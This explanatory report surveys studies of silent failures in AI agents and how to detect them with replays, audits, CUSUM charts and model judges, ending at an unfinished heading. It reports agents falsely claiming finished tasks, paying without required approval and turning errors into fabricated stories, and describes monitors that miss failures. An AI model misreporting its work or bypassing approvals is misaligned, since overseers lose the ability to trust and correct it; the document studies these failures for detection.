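Some alerts reach a person but explain almost nothing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one agent system in daily use, describes an evening summary that failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Earlier jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider, but three layers of software had each removed part of that explanation. Wu counts this as a silent failure because the alert gave no useful information. By the definition used here it was not silent,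 because the operator knew that the summary had failed and could investigate the hidden cause. Wu accepts that reasonable people might classify two or three of the study's incidents differently.

If an accountant finds an error after a month, the failure was silent for that month. The delay matters because the agents may repeat the error in other payments, and the money may become harder to recover. A failure can also come to light gradually. In August 2025, Anthropic was receiving complaints about Claude but could not yet distinguish them from ordinary feedback.

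Decisions with no agreed right answer are harder to classify. Suppose the delivery note existed and the agent settled for $4,800, when a firmer negotiator might have got $4,300. Nobody can say what the correct figure was, so calling the result a silent failure would only express a preference. It would be a failure if the company had set a standard that the agent did not meet, such as always making a counteroffer.

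A standard may also apply only to many decisions taken together. Rejecting one older job applicant can be a matter of judgement, but rejecting nearly all of them suggests that something is wrong. Someone who reviews one application at a time may never see the pattern.

### Four kinds of silent failure

The table gives an example of each kind in a finance department. A single incident can belong to more than one.

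| Kind | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted action | The agent reports that it has sent a supplier a formal objection, but it never sent one. | The outgoing messages |
| Plausible wrong answer | The agent reports that an invoice covers 40 pumps, when it covers 14. | The invoice |
| Right result by a forbidden route | The agent pays a genuine debt without the required second approval. | The approval record |
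| Error turned into false content | The warehouse lookup fails, and the agent reports that the warehouse has confirmed there was no delivery. | The raw result of the lookup |

An omitted action can be hard to notice because it leaves nothing to look at. For example, an agent at the home-security company Vivint sometimes failed to send customer surveys. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes agents that stop before finishing the task, raise no error and still give a fluent answer.

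*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for failures in which the agent claims to have finished the task. Advani compared agents' claims with the final state of the test environment in 9,876 customer-service runs. False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in settings where only the agent could change the environment, but 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could act too. This may be because a customer whose phone still doesn't work will say so, which makes it harder for the agent to declare success.

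Whether a model gives a plausible wrong answer depends partly on how it behaves when it is uncertain. In the multi-agent tests by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete answers with the wrong names or facts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing. Both are failures, but a program can easily check for an empty answer.

A right result reached by a forbidden route is easy to miss because checking the result confirms it. If the supplier really did deliver the parts, the $4,800 payment settled a genuine debt, yet the agents still broke the manager's condition. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such cases corrupt successes. (This is a different Cao from the one who studied authorization drift.)

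Researchers tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated airline and retail customers under written company policies. The benchmark mainly scores whether the agent completed the task. The researchers also checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes, answered every question, obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done and reported data accurately. Of the attempts the benchmark counted as successes, between 27% and 78% failed at least one of these checks. When those attempts no longer counted as successes, the share of tasks on which a model succeeded in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%, depending on the model and the type of customer.

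These figures also cover failures in which the agent did nothing prohibited. An agent that changes the right booking but never answers a question about luggage would count as a corrupt success. GPT-5 judged most of the checks, including those on its own runs. When the researchers read 131 cases by hand, they also found faults in the benchmark, such as task definitions that left out legitimate ways to complete the task.

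### When a model turns an error into a story

Wu calls a system "fail-plausible" if it converts an internal error into coherent but false output. In the clearest example, a system searched about 290 notes for common themes every night. A malformed character in text from the web broke a request to a language model, and the server returned an error. A logging mistake then saved the error message where the model's findings belonged. A later step prompted a model to find themes in those findings, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

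In another incident, the system saved one of its own alerts in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model answered as though it had been asked to deal with the alert, and told the user to change the computer's security settings.

In these cases, unlike other plausible wrong answers, the software had already detected an error. The error message should have gone to a person, but it went to a model as data, and the model made it unrecognisable. A more knowledgeable model might get fewer facts wrong, but the fabricated crisis therefore called for a different repair, which was to keep error messages out of the data. Wu credits a three-character change to the logging code with breaking the chain.

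Wu presents fail-plausible behaviour as specific to systems that generate language, and counts four incidents of it. But in one of them the call to the model had failed, and an ordinary script filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. Only the other three involve a model turning misplaced or unlabelled text into a false story. They show that this can happen in a working system, but are too few to show how often.

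### Eight weeks of incidents in one system

Wu's study is also the most detailed record of how long silent failures last and who finds them. It covers a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner digests and replies through chat apps. The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which it failed while all of its automated indicators looked healthy.

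| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between computers | 1 | Code worked on the development machine but not on the live one. |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days. |
| Errors lost or stripped of detail | 5 | The failed evening summary produced only a "502" message. |
| Fabricated content | 4 | The system reported a platform crisis that did not exist. |
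| Forgotten steps and faulty diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. |

Most of these are ordinary software and maintenance faults that a company could have without using any AI. An agent makes them harder to notice when it continues despite the fault and still produces readable output.

The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 60-day case, a backup failed because the operating system had denied it access to a disk. The operating system also denied access to the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. But Wu also describes the case as a 60-day investigation, in which the operators tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. For at least part of that time they knew the backup was failing but not why, so the 60 days overstate how long the failure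 was silent.

A person reading the system's output found roughly 70% of the failures. The comments that led to discoveries were as simple as "this digest looks shallow". Wu calls this figure qualitative and suggests that it may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The reader had also built the system and knew what the digests should contain. The manager in the invoice case had only a one-line confirmation to read.

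Wu later asked whether the system's checks could have caught the first 15 incidents in advance. They could not have fully prevented any of them, but could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that type of problem. The checks added after each incident would have blocked the same type of failure, at least in part, in 13 of the 15 cases (87%). This figure is Wu's assessment, not a count of repeat failures that the checks stopped.

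The checks caught none of the 15 silent incidents early, but a problem caught early would never have become a silent incident or been counted among them. The result is therefore little indication of how many failures the checks prevented. It does show that a large number of passing checks is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Sixty-seven of the checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

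The study is also limited to one system with one human operator, who classified the incidents together with an AI collaborator, Claude. Claude also helped to build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper. The reports are public, but nobody independent has repeated the classification. The study includes only failures that somebody eventually found, so any that were still silent in June are missing, and these could include the longest-lasting ones.

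### Code that passes its tests

Passing tests can hide a failure, just as a healthy dashboard can. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, on 150 programming tasks with known security weaknesses. In the 1,030 valid runs, automatic security checks flagged 252 cases of code that passed the available tests but appeared insecure. Manual review confirmed 170 of them.

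The study found 170 silent failures among 1,030 runs, some of which failed their tests. Some descriptions of the study wrongly say that all 1,030 passed. Calculating a rate for passing code would require the number of runs that passed.

In 82 of the 170 cases (48.2%), the agent left out a necessary protection. In 52 (30.6%), it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 (21.2%), it added an incomplete protection. In one task, a program passed text from outside straight to the command line, which would let an attacker run commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

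Another case closely resembles the invoice case. A planning agent divided a job into steps but left out the requirement that users could only access files in a safe folder. A second agent wrote the code as planned, and a reviewing agent approved it after checking that it worked. Reviewing agents rarely caught the weakness in the confirmed cases. This does not measure how well they review in general, because a weakness that a reviewer caught and had corrected would not have become a confirmed case.

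### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Ma and colleagues report that 75.17% of the failures in their tests were silent. These were mainly answers that were incomplete or too vague (47.61% of all failures) and answers with wrong facts (27.66%). Crashes, timeouts and empty answers made up nearly all the other failures. The 75.17% is a share of failures, not of all runs. The models tested were mostly small, and GPT-4o-mini classified the failures.

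Their use of "silent" also depends on the observer. A vague answer triggers no software error, but someone who reads it may see at once that it is useless. They classify an empty answer as an explicit failure in their table, yet it could go unnoticed if another agent reads it next and fills in the gap.

| Study | Figure | Share of what | Who or what missed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 75.17% | All failures in tests of multi-agent systems | The software's error reporting |
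| Bai and colleagues | 16.5% (170 of 1,030) | All valid runs on selected programming tasks | The available tests |
| Cao and colleagues | 27% to 78% | Runs that the benchmark scored as successful | The benchmark's scoring |
| Advani, customer service | 3% to 48% | Failed runs | Anyone who relied on the agent's claim |
| Advani, programming agents | 75.8% | Runs in which the agent assessed its own work and stated the result | Anyone who relied on the agent's claim |
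| Wu | 100% | Incidents chosen because they were silent | The automated checks |

These figures cannot be averaged or ranked because their numerators and denominators differ. The share of failures that are silent can also rise while a system gets safer. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices and makes 50 mistakes, 40 of them silent. After an improvement, it makes 10 mistakes, 9 of them silent. The silent share rises from 80% to 90%, although the number of silent failures falls from 40 to 9.

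The figures also don't estimate how often agents fail silently in companies. Bai and colleagues chose later tasks partly to find more examples of patterns they had already seen. Benchmarks also come with a correct answer or a known final state, so the researchers could count failures that nobody would otherwise have noticed. To estimate its own rate, a company would have to check a random sample of its agents' completed work against independent evidence, such as delivery records, and none of these studies did that for a business.

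### "Silent failure at scale"

A March 2026 CNBC article used the phrase "silent failure at scale" and illustrated it with two stories. In one, a drinks maker's AI system did not recognise products with new holiday labels and kept triggering extra production. In the other, a customer-service agent began granting refunds that broke company policy.

The phrase describes a real danger, since an agent can repeat the same mistake in every case it handles. But the article names neither company in its two stories and provides no logs for checking the cause. The drinks maker's problem may have been data drift, since the labels changed. Determining whether the refund agent had drifted would require earlier records. Both stories are plausible illustrations, but they are very weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

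A failure at Starbucks is better documented publicly, although the tool was an inventory counter, not an agent that delegates work. The company announced in September 2025 that it would use an app from the firm NomadGo to count supplies such as milk and syrup. It confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had dropped the app after nine months, following reports of inaccurate counts. According to The Next Web, Reuters had reported the miscounts in February, and Starbucks responded that the tool had improved product availability. About eight weeks later, Starbucks told NomadGo to stop. NomadGo's Greschler blamed a change of leadership and strategy, so the miscounts may not be the only reason.

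By February at the latest, the miscounts were no longer silent, because people who could withdraw the tool had heard about them. Those people kept it in use for several more weeks.

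## How small errors build up into large ones

While a failure stays silent, later steps can build on it. People often explain the danger with a simple calculation. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting all n steps of a task right is pⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of steps right has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 steps without an error. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%.

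Sinha and colleagues rearrange this formula to find H, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate s: H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Steps before the chance of success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

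An improvement in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% is hard to see in a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times longer. The same researchers asked models from 2025 to look up a list of numbers and add them in one answer, and found the longest list each could handle at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, these results correspond to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per number.

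### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every error as fatal, but many are harmless, such as a misspelt greeting to the supplier in the invoice case. If half of the errors have no effect on the outcome, an agent that is right on 95% of steps is effectively right on 97.5%, and its chance of success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%.

The formula also assumes that nobody corrects an error. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), a study of chains of two to seven agents, distinguishes false claims that the next agent corrects, weakens, preserves or amplifies. The formula counts all four as failures. Even an imperfect check can make a long task feasible. If a check after each step catches and repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of completing 20 steps correctly rises from 36% to 82%.

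A check can also spoil correct work. If this one wrongly changes 2% of the correct steps, the 20-step success rate falls to 56%, and at a little over 4% the check does more harm than good. A single review at the end that catches 80% of the errors gives the same 82%, but by then an agent may have sent a payment that the company cannot recover.

The remaining assumption is that errors are independent. If they aren't, the result can be better or worse than the formula predicts. Suppose 5% of invoices are of a kind that an agent misreads at every step, and it handles all the others perfectly. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, and it also completes 95% of 20-step tasks, because all its errors fall in the same 5% of runs. A company that applied the formula to the agent's accuracy per step would expect it to complete only 36%.

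### Why errors can be worse than independent

Some models imitate their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and also report it in benchmarks of household tasks, web research and online shopping. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect, but prompting models to check their own answers did not eliminate it.

Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, makes flawed runs worse. One wrong entry may become several, which gives a reviewer more to find and repair. It does not lower the chance that all n steps are correct, which pⁿ estimates, because it starts only after a first error, when the run is already flawed. It is therefore not a reason to think pⁿ is too optimistic, though writers often cite it as one.

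Checks are weaker when they share blind spots with the agents they check. Reid and colleagues use "monoculture collapse" to describe agents built on similar models failing on the same inputs. Suppose the check above uses the same model as the agent it checks, and half of the agent's errors come from a shared blind spot. The check then catches 40% of the errors instead of 80%, and the 20-step figure falls from 82% to 54%.

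Voting also helps less when agents make the same mistakes. If three agents are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If they are all wrong on the same questions, the majority is wrong on 10%, and the company pays for three answers that are no more reliable than one. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting among several answers from the same model only slightly increased the number of steps the model could complete.

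Agents may also agree when they should disagree. Reid and colleagues call this "conformity bias" and warn that it can produce a false consensus. Having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers should reduce the problem, but it would not remove blind spots the agents share. Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how common either problem is.

### DELEGATE-52

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft, 2026) measures how errors accumulate when a model edits the same documents many times. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

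Testing a long series of edits would normally require someone to write the correct result of each one. The researchers avoided this by using edits that can be reversed. In one example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. A new session, with no memory of the first, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original. Each test chained ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, repeating some edits when there were too few different ones.

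A separate program for each field compared the resulting document with the original. It scored content and ignored harmless differences in form. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while writing 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect. The documents were short, at about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, but the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary material.

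All 19 models lost content. By the end, the average loss was about 50%, and even the best three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25%. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 98% or more in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Longer documents made the losses worse. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Removing irrelevant material raised its main score from 71.5% to 77.8%. In a test of 100 interactions, its score fell to 58.7% and was still declining.

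### Do the losses compound?

If each round trip preserved the same share of what was left, the score after ten trips would be the first score raised to the tenth power, but the measured scores are higher.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
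| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.8% of the content in the first round trip, but in the tenth it lost only 1.6% of what remained. Assuming that the loss rate stays constant overstates the total loss for all five models, by 18 percentage points for Claude and by 7 to 25 points for the others.

Differences in how easily documents can be preserved are a likelier explanation for this than the model repairing its errors or becoming more careful. Each session received only the current version, so a model had no original from which to restore a lost figure. Suppose a model preserves half of its documents perfectly and keeps 88.4% of the content in the others at every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.2%, the same as Claude's. After ten it is 65%, well above the predicted 55%, even though neither group's rate of loss has changed.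 Repeating edits may also slow the loss, because an edit that has already removed a ledger's comments cannot remove them again.

The scores also measure something different from pⁿ, which is the chance of making no error at all. An average score of 73.1% could mean that every document lost about a quarter of its content or that most survived and a few were ruined, and Laban and colleagues' results are closer to the second. They counted a "critical failure" whenever one round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. Claude had at least one critical failure in 49.7% of its runs, and these failures accounted for 86% of its total loss. For the other models, critical failures accounted for 81% to 97% of the loss.

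In this benchmark, a few large errors caused most of the damage to documents, rather than a gradual accumulation of small ones. Sudden large changes are easier to find, but the stronger models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, so counting the entries in a ledger would miss much of the damage. Checking that the amounts still add up to the same total would catch more.

Performance on a short test is also a poor predictor of performance on a long task. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored within half a point of each other after one round trip but were almost 16 points apart after ten.

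### Objections to the benchmark

In the main test, models wrote out the whole document each time. The researchers also gave four GPT models a basic harness with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average, but by only about 3 points for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, Willison objected to this part of the study. He pointed out that reading a file and writing it back is "round-tripping with an extra step". Programming agents usually have a tool that replaces one passage and leaves the rest alone, but this harness did not. He accepted that a model could have made targeted replacements by running code. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which lost less from using tools than the two older models, also ran code more often. Other developers on Hacker News doubted that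 replacing single passages is more accurate than rewriting the whole file. Nobody in the discussion ran the benchmark with a better harness.

Another commenter noted that the study has no human baseline. A person who had to retype a ledger 20 times would also make mistakes, though few people would work that way.

Microsoft responded to the wider discussion with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The post describes the benchmark as a stress test that did not measure whether a model completed its tasks or satisfied users. It adds that production systems can reduce the losses with checks and specialised tools. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and the post gives no measurements of them.

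The results are most relevant to people who paste a document into a chat window and use whatever comes back, because they pass the whole text through the model. They are less relevant to an agent that edits one line of a file. They also probably understate how well current models perform, because the newest model tested dates from March 2026 and scores had risen from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

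### Error amplification in different arrangements

In DELEGATE-52, one model works on a document at a time. When several agents work together, their arrangement also affects how far an error spreads. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements. It tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, and gave each arrangement the same total token budget.

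The study is the source of the widely repeated claim that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when an orchestrator checks their work.

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | "Trace-level" amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
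| Orchestrator with sub-agents | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator, with messages between sub-agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often, because a single agent already failed on 53% of the tasks, so no arrangement could fail even twice as often. According to the paper, tasks failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often, and its overall success rates, used in the third column, imply an even smaller increase. In the researchers' statistical model, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance (p = 0.658).

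The independent agents did worse, but the design gave them no way to correct errors. A final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of why an orchestrator helps. Suppose three agents work on separate parts of a job, each with a 10% chance of error. If nobody checks the parts, the chance of at least one error is 27%. If an orchestrator catches and repairs 75% of the errors, that chance falls to 7%. The paper would call the 27% an amplification of 2.7, because it compares the whole job with one agent's part. But a single agent that did all three parts with the same accuracy would also have a 27% chance of error, so the increase comes from the amount of work, not the number of agents.

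Kim and colleagues found that agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently and in 8.3% when an orchestrator combined their work. But agents that communicate can also misread one another or do conflicting work. These coordination failures occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and in 12.4% when sub-agents could also message one another.

Whether extra agents improved the final result depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with sub-agents raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, because agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the same arrangement cut the score from 0.568 to 0.282. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. The group split these steps among several agents and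 used much of its budget on messages. A larger budget might reduce the loss.

The researchers also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 results on two benchmarks, but the statistical term for it was no longer significant once they accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark. The 45% figure is a reasonable starting point for a trial, but not an established threshold.

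Mixing models did not clearly help in a small test of 13 mixed groups on web research, though it could in principle reduce shared blind spots. Mixed groups with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 points lower than groups using only the stronger model, while mixed groups of debating peers scored 2 points higher. A weaker model may bring different blind spots, but it also makes more errors.

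### Experiments with deliberately faulty agents

Researchers can also study how errors spread by introducing them on purpose. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in a group unreliable and measured how much the group's results worsened. (This is a different Huang from the one who studied gray failure.) Without the other agents knowing, they either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages.

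Performance fell by 23.7% in linear groups, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in groups of peers, and by 5.5% in hierarchies. The researchers attribute the smaller drop in hierarchies to a senior agent that sees several answers to the same problem. If they are right, a hierarchy in which each worker does a different part would not have this protection, because the senior agent would have no answers to compare.

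The choice of tasks may also have favoured hierarchies. Faulty agents did the most damage in programming, where performance fell by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. Both hierarchical systems worked on all four kinds of task, while one of the two linear systems and one of the two peer systems only did programming. This cannot explain why linear groups did worse than groups of peers, since both had the same mix of tasks.

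Errors that left the code running but made it do the wrong thing caused more harm than errors that broke its logic. The researchers then told each agent to challenge the messages it received and added an inspector to review and correct them. At best, this recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the ranking of arrangements is more useful today than the percentages.

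A later study, *From Spark to Fire* (2026), is less encouraging about reviewers. It placed one traceable error in each of six agent frameworks and counted how many agents adopted it. In five of the six, every agent eventually did, even though some of these frameworks had agents assigned to review or test the work. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues' inspector had the specific job of correcting messages, whereas an agent called a reviewer may only check whether the work looks complete.

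A company could run a similar test on its own agents. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes measuring how each agent responds to an error in its input, then combining those responses along the workflow to predict how easily errors will spread through the system. An agent that corrects most of the errors it receives protects every agent after it, so its position in the chain matters as well as its accuracy.

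### When another agent helps

An extra agent can keep an error from spreading if it has something to check the work against, such as a second answer or the original document, and can stop or correct the work before anyone relies on it. An agent that receives only the previous agent's output has little basis for doubting that output. It adds another step where something can go wrong, and its approval may make the result look better supported than it is.

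In the invoice case, a reviewer that read only the handoff form would have approved it, because the form was complete and the amount was within the limit. A reviewer using a different model with no shared blind spots would have done the same. A reviewer with the manager's original instruction could have noticed the missing delivery-note condition, but it would have needed to do so before the reconciliation agent called the payment tool.

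Hierarchies also contain some errors better than others. A supervisor can catch a worker's wrong answer by comparing it with another worker's. But if the supervisor leaves out a condition when it assigns the work, all the workers receive the same incomplete task, and their answers may agree despite the omission.

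## Detecting drift and silent failure in operation

The company in the invoice case could have used any of several methods to find out, before its new model went live or soon afterwards, that the model was dropping conditions. Each method misses some kinds of failure.

### Fixed tests and replayed traffic

The simplest method is to run the same test tasks every night and after every change, then compare the scores. Because the inputs stay the same, data drift cannot explain a change in the scores. But the method misses anything the tasks leave out. Every task in the company's settlement evaluation had a delivery note on file, so the evaluation could not test cases where the note was missing. Anthropic's evaluations likewise failed to detect its 2025 server faults.

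A score can also hide a change in behaviour. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, tested a newer model as a data analyst and found that it scored nine points higher than its predecessor. When he read the transcripts, he saw that the new model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap how many rows a database query returns. This cast doubt on the apparent gain.

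Replaying real traffic covers situations that nobody thought to write a test for. The company stores the instructions its managers gave last month and gives them to both the old and the new version of the agent. Suppose 200 of those instructions contain a condition, and the old version omits it from 4 handoffs while the new version omits it from 60. If somebody compared the handoffs with the instructions, a difference that large would be obvious the same afternoon.

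A handoff is easy to replay because it depends only on the manager's instruction. A negotiation is harder to replay because the supplier's stored reply no longer fits once the new version sends a different message. Replaying a negotiation therefore requires the same kind of simulated environment as rerunning a failed task. The company would also have to run replays on a schedule, because a provider may change its service without notice.

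### Comparing distributions

The company can also compare the agent's behaviour this week with last month's, for example how often it calls each tool or how long its handoffs are. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the length of outputs, their similarity to earlier outputs and the age of retrieved documents.

A common statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the old handoffs and 65% of the new ones have ten words or fewer, and the gap is widest at that length, the test statistic is 0.35. The company then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The test could have detected the change in the invoice case, because the new model wrote shorter summaries.

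The test does not need correct answers for comparison, but it does not show whether a change is harmful. Data drift can also trigger it, as when managers start giving simpler instructions. It misses changes that do not affect the totals. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that continues to approve 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change. The paper suggests also tracking the agent's stated reasoning, which it describes as only a proxy for how the agent decides.

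### Random audits and the arithmetic of delay

People still find many failures that automated checks miss. A reader noticed most of the incidents in Wu's study, and Anthropic says that teams without evaluations often reach a breaking point when users report that an agent feels worse after a change. These accounts are a good reason to have someone read the agent's work regularly, though they don't show how often people miss failures.

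hamel.dev, a site about evaluating AI products, recommends combining a random sample with targeted review. Checking the largest payments may find more costly errors per hour, but only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. The reviewer also needs the original instruction.

Audits take time to reveal a change. Suppose an agent's error rate rises from 5% to 8%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of cases it must check in each period is:

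n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,055 cases. At 50 cases a day, collecting them takes three weeks after the change, on top of the three weeks needed for the baseline. An agent that handles 1,000 cases a day would make about 630 extra errors in the three weeks after the change.

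Rare failures take even longer to find. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 a day will come across an error about once every 20 days.

### Cumulative-sum charts

The company does not have to wait for the end of a fixed period. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is how far today's result is above the baseline, in standard deviations, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a threshold.

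With 50 checked cases a day and a 5% error rate, the company expects 2.5 errors a day, with a standard deviation of about 1.54. An 8% rate would produce 4 a day on average, which is 0.97 standard deviations higher. If κ is 0.5, S grows by about 0.47 a day and passes a threshold of 5 after roughly 11 days. This is faster than three weeks partly because the calculation treats the 5% baseline as known. A lower threshold would give earlier alarms but more false ones.

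A CUSUM's accuracy depends on its baseline. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used CUSUMs to monitor the text, tool calls and errors in each step of an agent's run. A monitor calibrated on one model and applied to another did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. It worked much better after Dubey recalibrated it on the second model, but it still missed slow changes of goal.

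*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a similar result. CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini detected drift in 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one other model and 1 of 18 with another. A company that switches models may therefore need a new baseline just when drift is most likely. If the new model is already dropping conditions, that behaviour will count as normal in the baseline.

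### Model judges

A model judge is a language model used to assess whether an agent's work is acceptable. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), judges are the most common way to monitor language-model applications for drift. A judge can check every case, but its mistakes distort the error rate estimated from its assessments.

Suppose a judge catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good cases. When the true error rate is 5%, it flags 0.8 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.75% of cases. When the true rate is 8%, it flags 11%. The flag rate rises by only 2.25 percentage points when the error rate rises by 3, and the false flags add noise, so the company needs more cases to detect the change.

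| True change in error rate | Change the judge reports | Cases per period with perfect checking | Cases per period with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 8.75% to 9.5% | 8,150 | 23,100 |
| 5% to 8% | 8.75% to 11% | 1,055 | 2,750 |
| 5% to 10% | 8.75% to 12.5% | 430 | 1,055 |

The judge may still be faster. At 1,000 cases a day, it would collect 2,750 in less than three days, while a person checking 50 a day would take about three weeks to collect 1,055.

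If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can calculate the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a correction that here gives (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 5%. To estimate the error rates, people have to label some of the same cases. In one of the paper's examples, with a less accurate judge, about 200 labelled cases narrowed the estimate to a range of 10 percentage points, which would be far too wide to tell 5% from 8%.

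The 80% in this example may be generous. Dubey assumed that a judge would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy runs, but in testing, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. Judges do better with narrow questions. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two judges agreed on the type of failure in 67% of runs, and on whether the final answer matched a known correct answer in 94%.

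The judge model can drift too. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested the same judge model and prompt on two versions of the software that runs the model. The judge flagged 33 of 100 correct runs on the older version and 23 on the newer one. A company that watched only the flag rate could have mistaken the drop for an improvement in its agent.

### IBM's anomaly detectors

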